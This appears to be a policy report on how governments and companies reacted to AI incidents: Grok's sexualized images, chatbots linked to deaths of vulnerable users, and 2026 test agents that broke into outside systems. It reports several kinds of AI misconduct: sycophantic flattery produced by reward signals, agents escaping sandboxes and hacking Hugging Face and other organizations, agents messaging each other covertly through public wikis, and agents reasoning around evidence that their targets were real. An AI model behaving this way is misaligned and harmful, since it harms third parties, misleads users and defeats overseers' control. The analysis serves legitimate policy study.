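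The government planned to amend the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected that chatbots would probably need their own rules, which would complicate a law he already considered too prescriptive. The House of Lords wanted to go further than the government and voted on March 18 to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*.

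The bill became law on April 29. Some of its measures do not depend on any further decision about chatbots:

- It makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "nudification" tool, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* explains. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* adds that the new offenses on image generators apply to companies as well as individuals.
- Companies must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of learning that the person in it did not consent, and must prevent people from uploading it again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

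Even these measures may not all be in force yet. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marks some provisions as "prospective", meaning they have no start date or have never taken effect.

Starmer's promise about chatbots depends on ministers making new regulations. The act lets them amend the Online Safety Act in this way to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content. The regulations can cover any internet service that can produce such content, and companies that break them could face penalties of up to 10% of their global revenue. Until ministers make these regulations, a chatbot that Ofcom could not regulate in February remains outside the illegal-content rules.

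Lawyers disagree about what happened to the Lords' proposal. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the final act makes it an offense to develop or offer chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. Stephenson Harwood's summary lists the nudification offense but no separate one for chatbots. The government had preferred regulation to criminal penalties, so Clyde & Co may be describing the narrower offenses covering image generators.

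Some of the act would probably have passed without Grok, since the government announced several new online safety offenses and measures during 2025 and then put them into the act, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. The power over chatbots is more closely connected to the images, because Starmer promised it less than two weeks after Ofcom explained what it could not do about Grok.

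### A ban inside a law that loosened other rules

Negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament agreed to ban nudification systems on May 7, 2026, after nine hours of talks. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes this as a new ban that came "in the wake of the Grok scandal". The European Parliament later approved the whole law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban began to apply on December 2.

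The EU ban applies to anyone who uses AI to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and to companies that sell systems intended for this or lacking reasonable safeguards against it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. The safeguard rule matters most to Grok's rivals, whose chatbots are general-purpose products.

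The ban is also narrower than the abuse that led to it. According to the agreed text that Agence Europe obtained, the prohibition on intimate images should cover only realistic depictions of intimate parts, such as genitals or exposed breasts, and of sexually explicit activities. Fake pictures of adults in ordinary bikinis would apparently be legal under the ban, although users had asked Grok for huge numbers of them. The US senators had written specifically about images that stop short of nudity.

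The law that imposed a new prohibition on image generators also gave many AI developers more time to comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include ones used in employment, education, migration and critical infrastructure, would otherwise have started on August 2, 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, gained 16 months and now have until December 2027. Those built into products such as toys have until August 2028. Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, described this as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Lawmakers were evidently alarmed by one use of AI, but that did not make them stricter about AI in general.

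### Bans, inquiries and lawsuits against Musk's companies

Many reactions were as narrow as those in July. Rankin reports that Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. The European Commission opened its formal investigation of X on January 26, and Britain's data protection regulator began investigating X and xAI on February 3.

Vergnolle's forthcoming study of X's duties under the DSA found that none of the company's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. On December 3, 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened its case, she still treated the outcome as undecided.

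Ofcom had not reached a decision either. In October it narrowed its case to X's handling of illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that users of some accounts could see pornography without proving their age. X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. So far, the general laws have progressed faster than the investigations of the company that caused the scandal.

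On November 23, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX, X and Grok's developer, under their states' consumer protection laws. Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards. It is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, an order to stop, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. Oregon is seeking similar remedies. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the companies had treated the lack of safeguards as "a feature, not a bug", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026).

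Virginia bases its case partly on the claim that most major AI developers designed their products so that users could not make sexualized images, while Musk's companies declined to do so. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar argument after the July posts, when they criticized xAI for skipping safety reports that other developers publish. If the court accepts Virginia's account, the case will give other states little reason to sue developers whose safeguards work.

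The force scale has no level for a pending lawsuit, so the table counts it as an inquiry.

| Reaction | Reach | Force | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI restricts image generation and editing | The model itself | Voluntary change | Stated |
| Malaysia and Indonesia announce temporary bans | The model itself | Enforceable order | Stated |
| Ofcom and the Commission investigate X | The developer's other products | Inquiry | Stated |
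| Virginia and Oregon sue | The developer's other products | Inquiry | Stated |
| US senators question six platforms | Named other developers | Criticism | Stated, alongside abuse of other chatbots |
| British act bans nudification tools | All developers | Enforceable law, once in force | Plausible |
| British act lets ministers regulate chatbots | All developers | Enforceable only after regulations | Plausible |
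| EU bans nudification systems | All developers | Enforceable law | Plausible |

### Why the images led to general rules

Four differences from July might explain the wider reaction: the images had identifiable victims, existing law had a gap, suitable bills were already under way, and people could commit the same abuse with other tools. Two episodes are too few to separate these explanations cleanly. The image abuse also went on for weeks, while the worst of the July posts lasted about 16 hours. And by January, officials were dealing with a company that had already embarrassed itself twice in 2025.

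The people who reacted clearly cared about the victims. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom opened its investigation after the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child abuse material, said Grok had produced sexualized images of adults and children. Michael McNamara, the Parliament's other lead negotiator, defended the EU ban, saying nudification apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". The ban's text, which Jarovsky quotes, protects an "identifiable natural person" who has not given explicit consent.

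Grok also insulted identifiable people in July, including President Erdoğan and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, but they were powerful public figures. The people in the images were often private individuals, some of them children. Child sexual abuse material is also much more clearly illegal than an offensive political post. These differences help explain why so many officials acted and why few people defended Grok. They don't explain why officials acted against other companies, since Virginia and Oregon were concerned about the same victims and sued only Musk's companies.

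The gap in the law better explains Britain's response. Ofcom publicly identified a gap in its powers, Starmer promised to fix it, and any fix written in terms of how chatbots work would also cover Grok's rivals. The American lawsuits are consistent with this explanation, because the two states could already use their consumer protection laws against one company and did not need a new rule for everyone.

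However, the gap already existed in July, and nobody closed it then. It was also in the rules for standalone chatbots, while the public scandal was mostly about Grok on X, which Ofcom could already investigate. Vergnolle disputes that the EU had much of a gap. She argues that the DSA should have prevented the scandal and questions whether new provisions are better than vigorous enforcement of existing ones. Her argument is strong for Grok on X but weaker for a small company's nudification app, because the DSA duties she relies on apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

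The reactions became law quickly because legislators could add them to bills already in progress. Starmer made his announcement in February 2026 and had the new power by the end of April. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, a few weeks before the images appeared, so nobody could have added a ban to it in July. The contrast with July is weaker in Britain, where the Crime and Policing Bill had been before Parliament since February 2025.

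By December, the debate around the bill in Britain had changed. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a member of the Lords described a test in which ChatGPT gave advice on self-harm and listed pills for an overdose to an account posing as a 13-year-old. The peer argued that the Online Safety Act did not clearly cover chatbots. On December 3, a Commons committee questioned the technology secretary, and the government said it would look at how to regulate chatbots. Concern about ChatGPT had therefore prepared the way for a rule that ministers later justified by citing the backlash against Grok. Passing a general rule takes political support as well as a bill to carry it, and the omnibus was originally meant to reduce regulation.

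The abuse of other tools gave lawmakers a direct reason to look beyond xAI. WIRED had shown that people could make bikini deepfakes with Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, and the senators cited its report in their letter. Ofcom had already fined an AI nudification site for inadequate age checks before it opened the Grok case. In the same month, it began investigating Novi, the company behind the AI service Joi.com, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*. McNamara's statement on the EU ban concerned nudification apps in general and did not mention Grok.

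Virginia's claim that most major developers had safeguards is consistent with this evidence, because safeguards can fail. The WIRED report described users exchanging tips for getting around them. Grok made the abuse unusually easy and public, but banning Grok alone would have left people with other ways to make the same kind of pictures.

In July, by comparison, the immediate cause was text that only xAI used, so the suspicion that rival chatbots might do the same remained mostly theoretical. Of the four explanations, this one best accounts for the reach of the EU ban. In Britain, the legal gap also contributed. In both places, lawmakers used the bills to turn a demand for general rules into law within months.

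## Chatbots that harmed vulnerable users, 2025

During 2025, lawsuits and news reports linked chatbots from OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI to deaths or to sexual conversations with children. Earlier scandals had mostly begun with one company's product, but similar harms now came to light at several companies within months, and officials wrote to much of the industry at once. Groups of US attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, sent two joint letters to the same list of AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions.

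Officials who write to many companies may be responding to a fault the companies share, or they may be blaming the rest for what a few did, and the letters can be identical in either case.

### Flattery, role play and deaths

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it much too eager to please. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

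The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor replies that agree with the user. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, its term for this behavior, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the company released it.

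In August, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", as quoted in 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. Reuters also reported on an elderly man who died after forming a relationship with one of Meta's chatbots.

Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, had faced a lawsuit since 2024 over the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida. On August 26, 2025, OpenAI was sued over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025), in which the FTC commissioner explains his vote for the agency's inquiry.

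MLex (2026) reports that by June 2026, families and vulnerable adults had filed many such lawsuits against AI companies, including at least 20 over deaths. Plaintiffs can prove that a conversation took place more easily than they can prove what it caused.

### The August letter

On August 25, 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to the heads of AI companies about children's safety. The letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG (2025)), has 13 addressees: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. 404 Media counted 11, leaving out Microsoft and Nomi. Luka makes Replika, so the letter went to 12 separate companies.

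The attorneys general called the revelations about Meta's policies "an instructive opportunity" to convey their concerns and said they were "uniformly revolted". They added that such risks were not limited to Meta and cited two lawsuits. In one, against Google, a sexualized chatbot had allegedly steered a teenager toward suicide. In the other, a Character.AI chatbot had allegedly suggested that a teenager should kill his parents.

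Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* explains that the lawsuit behind the Google example was against both Google and Character.AI, and that the chatbot was Character.AI's. The letter therefore contained specific accusations about the chatbots of only two companies, Meta and Character.AI. It contained none about ChatGPT, because the Raine lawsuit came a day later.

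The letter threatened that companies would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children, but NAAG acknowledged that it proposed no specific enforcement action.

### The December letter

On December 9, 42 attorneys general wrote to the same 13 addressees, this time about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs as well as children's safety. They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026. The letter's main text doesn't attribute any of the harms to a named company, but its footnotes identify some of the chatbots. The table combines evidence from the letter (Attorneys General, 2025) with Meador's account of the Raine case.

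| Addressee | Examples of harm tied to its products |
|---|---|
| Meta | The death of a 76-year-old from New Jersey |
| OpenAI | A murder-suicide in Connecticut, the suicide of a 16-year-old in California, a case of dangerous delusions |
| Character Technologies | The suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida, sexual and manipulative conversations with accounts registered to children |
| Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Google, Luka and Replika, Microsoft, Nomi AI, Perplexity AI, xAI | None |

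The attorneys general also cited the death of a 35-year-old in Florida and a case of poisoning without identifying the chatbot involved.

By this count, nine of the 12 companies received the letter without any specific charge against their products. That is a rough measure of how far the attorneys general extended blame, and probably an overestimate. Meador cites a report that a Nomi AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself, an incident the letter left out. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy had fined Replika €5 million over its handling of personal data, including inadequate age checks. Neither letter nor Meador's statement gives an example of harm for Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Microsoft, Perplexity or xAI.

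The attorneys general had a reason to write to companies they had not accused. They argued that developers had rushed to adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had also used on ChatGPT, and that this method is known to reward replies that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. If the method causes the harm, every company that uses it has the problem, including those that have not been sued.

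Part of that argument rests on a single company's experience. The attorneys general wrote that "GenAI developers admit" unintended sycophancy can raise safety concerns, but they cited only OpenAI's post about its April update.

Their definitions were also very broad. They called output delusional if it was false or likely to mislead the user, including when a chatbot presents itself as human. Every chatbot sometimes makes false statements, so this definition covers all 12 companies without further evidence.

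The demands were far more detailed than those in August. Companies were to test models for sycophancy before release, show permanent warnings on the screen, let outsiders audit their systems, and recall products they could not make safe. They were also to notify users who had seen potentially harmful outputs and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions.

Joint letters from attorneys general have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out, but they put companies on notice and can strengthen a later lawsuit. The attorneys general warned that inadequate safeguards might already violate state laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy.

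MLex reports that one of them, Florida's James Uthmeier, filed a wide-ranging civil lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Uthmeier had signed both letters. The warning had gone to a dozen companies, but he sued one whose product the December letter had already tied to deaths.

### The FTC's seven orders

On September 11, 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how companies test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It sent orders to companies in six corporate groups: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025).

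Unlike the letters, the orders were compulsory. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to file a report sworn to by one of its officials. The questions covered how the company makes money from engagement, how it enforces age limits, which model each chatbot runs on, and which safeguards it considered but rejected. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, so they did not require any company to change its chatbot.

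The FTC's choice of recipients only loosely followed the known incidents. Meador referred to cases involving ChatGPT, Character.AI, Meta and Nomi, yet Nomi received no order, while Alphabet, Snap and xAI each received one. The FTC also left out Anthropic, Apple, Microsoft and Perplexity, all of which the attorneys general had included. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, later told MLex that the agency had chosen companies "very selectively" because it didn't want the study to last forever.

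Meador gave another reason for looking beyond the companies with known cases. He wanted the study to find out "whether and why" the most advanced models behave this way, and he quoted a White House plan's statement that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. On this view, ignorance about how the models work justifies questioning several developers, even without proof that they share a fault.

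The inquiry has produced no public findings yet. In June 2026, Ferguson said that data was arriving and that he expected to release a report "sometime next year". He considered that fast, since such studies usually take about five years. He also said he wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement actions. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) describes a separate FTC investigation.

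### California's rule for companion chatbots

California moved faster than the FTC and had a new law on companion chatbots and children's safety by mid-October 2025. Davis+Gilbert's *FTC Probes AI Companion Chatbots for Risks to Minors* (2025) added the law, SB 243, to its advice for companies. Any company that offers a companion chatbot in California must comply, even if its chatbot has never harmed anyone. Mills adds that the law gives people a right to sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator.

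By June 2026, at least seven states, including California, had enacted restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex. By August, legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose warns that these could become a patchwork that is hard to comply with and still fails to protect children.

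MLex presents the state rules as a response to the wave of lawsuits, which makes a causal link plausible. But the lawsuits concerned several companies, so no single chatbot's conduct explains the laws. Ferguson complained that anecdotes and high-profile incidents dominated the debate. If he is right, a few well-known cases strongly influenced rules for everyone.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI announced the best-documented changes. It promised to test for sycophancy before launching a model and to treat problems with a model's behavior or personality as reasons to block a release. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to consider an early trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI published these plans on May 2, before either letter or the FTC's orders, so it was responding to its own mistake, not to official pressure.

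Replika's maker is a more useful test because neither letter tied it to a specific harm. After the August letter, a spokesperson told 404 Media that the company shared the attorneys general's commitment to protecting children and that Replika was for adults only. The spokesperson listed the product's age checks, content filters and reporting tools but announced nothing new.

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that some developers had added safeguards after reports linking general-purpose chatbots to people harming themselves. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* doesn't identify the developers, so some may have had no such incident with their own chatbots. It also cites experts who doubt that all the safeguards work.

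Better evidence exists, but the public may never see most of it. The attorneys general asked companies to email their replies rather than publish them. The FTC ordered each company to report which safeguards it tested, added or removed after release. The answers could show whether Snap, for example, changed its chatbot after the Raine lawsuit, but the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

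### How the case scores

As before, letters count as criticism and pending lawsuits as inquiries.

| Reaction | Reach | Force | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws its update | The model itself | Voluntary change | Stated |
| OpenAI adds sycophancy to its launch tests | The developer's other products | Voluntary change | Stated |
| 44 attorneys general write in August | Named other developers | Criticism | Stated |
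| FTC questions seven companies | Named other developers | Inquiry | Stated by one commissioner |
| 42 attorneys general write in December | Named other developers | Criticism | Stated |
| California regulates companion chatbots | All developers that offer them there | Enforceable law | Plausible |
| Florida sues OpenAI | The developer's other products | Inquiry | Plausible |

California's law makes this a broad reaction. The letters and the FTC's orders also went to other developers, but they would count as broad only if they led a company to change its practice.

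### Shared fault or transferred blame?

The August letter is the better evidence of transferred blame. Meta's guidelines were one company's decision, much like xAI's instructions to Grok, and are not evidence of what Apple or Anthropic allowed. Many of the same attorneys general had written to Meta in May about its celebrity chatbots, which had exposed children to sexual content. They could have addressed the whole industry then, since a lawsuit against Character.AI was already public. They did so only after Meta's policy leaked, and that policy concerned only the company they had already written to.

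The attorneys general may instead have written to so many companies in August because they distrusted the technology industry in general and a warning took little effort. Their letter said that social media had harmed children partly because government watchdogs had acted too slowly, and added, "Lesson learned." In that case, Meta's chatbots prompted the letter but don't explain why it went to so many companies. The senators who wrote to six platforms about sexualized images in January 2026 may have reasoned similarly.

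The December letter is more consistent with a fault that chatbots share, because its argument is about a training method. GAO also says that chatbots in general tend to flatter people and reinforce their views, and that there is no universal way to turn this off.

However, OpenAI's account also limits that argument. The company fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version of the same model, whose replies it described as more balanced. Training with human feedback may make every chatbot somewhat sycophantic, but the degree seems to depend on how a developer combines its reward signals, so a shared method doesn't prove that every company has an equally serious problem. The method explains Meta's policy even less, since a chatbot that follows permissive instructions can behave badly without any fault in training.

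Researchers could help separate the two explanations by having the same long conversations with every company's chatbot, posing as children and as people with delusions, and comparing the failure rates. If Anthropic's or Microsoft's chatbot failed about as often as ChatGPT, the fault was shared and the attorneys general were right to include those companies. If it rarely failed, its maker was accused because of other companies' conduct. It would be stronger evidence of transferred blame if a company passed such tests and still faced the same demands afterward.

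The attorneys general wrote that many of their offices had received similar complaints, but did not say which companies the complaints were about. If the complaints covered all 12 companies, the attorneys general had more evidence of a shared fault than they cited in their footnotes. If nearly all the complaints were about Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, the other nine companies were on the list mainly because they also make chatbots.

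## AI agents that acted without permission, 2026

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an AI agent as a model connected to tools and designed to act over many steps on its own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents had taken harmful actions against outsiders during tests of the agents' hacking ability.

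Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases and named the disclosure as its reason. Governments responded more slowly. By early October, US officials had opened investigations and obtained voluntary promises from developers, but state attorneys general were still urging Congress to pass a law.

### Harmful actions nobody had asked for

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal test. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a late-July test in which agents took harmful actions aimed at real people and organizations. According to Willison, four researchers revealed in early September that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging messages through public wikis, including an old German-language one.

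The agents did things that neither the testers nor anyone else had requested, which brings these incidents closer to misalignment than offensive speech is. Tay, by contrast, repeated slogans that users fed it, and Grok undressed people in photographs on request. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the actions of the company's own models as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

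The agents used methods nobody had intended, but they were not pursuing goals of their own. The British institute concluded that they were trying to complete the exercise it had set. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) likewise reports no evidence of a model with its own goal, and adds that the company had wrongly told its models they had no internet access.

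OpenAI also found that agents it had meant to keep apart had cooperated. The main agents involved ran on the same model, so this is weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies would cooperate.

### What OpenAI suspended

No developer appears to have withdrawn a model from public use because of these incidents. OpenAI said on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal research prototype involved in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it, but it had never planned to release that prototype. OpenAI's statements describe no similar step for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

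The effect on OpenAI's research was greater. Right after the incident, the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. On August 26, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

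OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

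OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Astra had no part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI might have delayed Astra even without the incident, so the immediate pause on running code is better evidence of the incident's effect than the delay.

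Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the pause could be a guide for handling later safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view but says there is no guarantee that OpenAI or Anthropic will give themselves enough time before moving ahead.

### Anthropic searches its own records

On July 23, Anthropic began a review to look for the kind of conduct OpenAI had described. It examined 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, in three incidents. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the access.

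On July 30, Anthropic published the findings of a check of its own systems, credited OpenAI's disclosure with prompting the check, and urged other laboratories to do the same. Companies would normally keep such a check private, and no other company in the cases so far had openly cited a competitor's incident as the reason for one.

The review was a reaction to OpenAI, but much of what followed was a reaction to Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, once it saw signs that Claude had reached the internet. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test, and it asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt precautions, including sealing tests off from the internet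 by default and stating in the instructions what is off limits.

According to the same document, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and began a company-wide security effort that month. This work came too early to be a reaction to the incidents.

Anthropic at first presented its incidents as quite different from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed environment, whereas Claude had used a connection left open by mistake. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it said they reflected both poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had reasoned their way around evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

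Other developers disclosed incidents. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Meta said its agents had hacked companies after they were mistakenly given internet access during tests. Meta promised to investigate and publish more. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) also names the Chinese company Moonshot, but that is weak evidence.

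OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months without telling the public, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). Its openness about Hugging Face is also less impressive than it looks, because Hugging Face had already reported an intrusion on July 16.

Both companies' leaders then asked for more than changes to testing. In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would welcome safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for companies to coordinate their pace. This was a shift from February, when the company weakened its own commitment to pause training, as Axios reported.

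### Tighter testing in Britain

The AI Security Institute discovered its own incident on July 28. Within about an hour it had ended the tests and isolated the machines involved. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so it did not blame the models alone.

The institute's staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default. The institute is also adding live monitoring, checking that each task is solvable as intended, and auditing past tests for similar behavior. These changes to its own procedures will affect any developer whose models it tests, including those whose agents did nothing wrong, but they don't require any developer to change a product.

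In the same period, a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single, independent AI oversight body with a basis in law. The International Bar Association mentions the report in an article about the agent incidents, but the committee was responding to other problems, such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data.

### What Washington did, and when

President Trump signed an executive order in June that created a framework for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). The order cannot be a reaction to OpenAI's disclosure, which came in July.

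The framework is voluntary and poorly suited to what happened, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that the framework reportedly doesn't require safety tests before a company uses a model internally.

The quickest response in Congress was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. The attack gave the sponsors a good argument for the bill, but they had already written it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face reported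 the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause.

The bill's reporting requirement would not have covered the attack. Companies would have to report certain grave events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested at the time.

Around the end of September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that US hacking laws are badly suited to autonomous agents. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the main federal law applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to access Hugging Face's computers. In Britain, a publicly identified gap in the law helped turn the scandal over Grok's images into a general rule. The same could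 happen in the United States, although American officials have other laws they can use against a company.

Trump rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown and largely kept to his existing policy. In the last days of September, the leading developers made safety commitments at the White House on how they govern and account for their development work. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC can enforce these commitments, which would give them more force than most voluntary changes.

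On September 30, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The investigation is separate from the FTC's study of companion chatbots. It reportedly covers agents that operated outside their test environments, and reportedly includes METR, which evaluates AI models.

The FTC may have begun its investigation over other concerns and added the agents later. The New York Post reported that the investigation had been under way for months, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), but OpenAI's disclosure was only ten weeks old.

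In late September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents linked to the company and its models. Mawson (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that Bonta also joined more than 20 other attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models urgently.

Alabama may also have opened an investigation, but the source is another AI-generated summary, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

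### "Rogue" AI or careless companies?

Much of the press described the models as having gone "rogue". Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* collects examples from the first weeks of coverage, including one from The Hill. The word implies that an AI system rebelled, in which case others might too, and it makes sense to restrict them all. It makes more sense to take action against the company if it ran a dangerous test without proper precautions.

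Glyn Moody, writing for Techdirt, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, thinks such language helps companies escape liability. At a Reuters event on September 25, he said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, people don't ask "what do we do about the tool?" He also said it was not the time for new laws.

Ferguson's comparison is weak because nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, but his conclusion is stronger. OpenAI admits that it ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. It later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's normal setup and found that the setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its existing monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before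 the breach. One of its teams had noticed unauthorized internet access in late May.

Blaming companies for the incidents could still lead to a new standard for businesses that had nothing to do with them. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that any business using agents will need detailed logs of who authorized what. So far, this is one commentator's prediction.

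Others saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot, an incident that reveals a danger without causing a catastrophe. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls it the clearest one so far. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone, took it as a reason to stop making models smarter, which he thought would probably require global cooperation. OpenAI also called the attack a warning shot "for us and for the world".

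OpenAI had something to gain from that description, since a danger shared by every laboratory would embarrass it less than a mistake of its own. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, added that investors take stories about dangerous models as signs that the models are powerful. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a publicity stunt. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes basic break-ins that the company had failed to notice, one of them since April.

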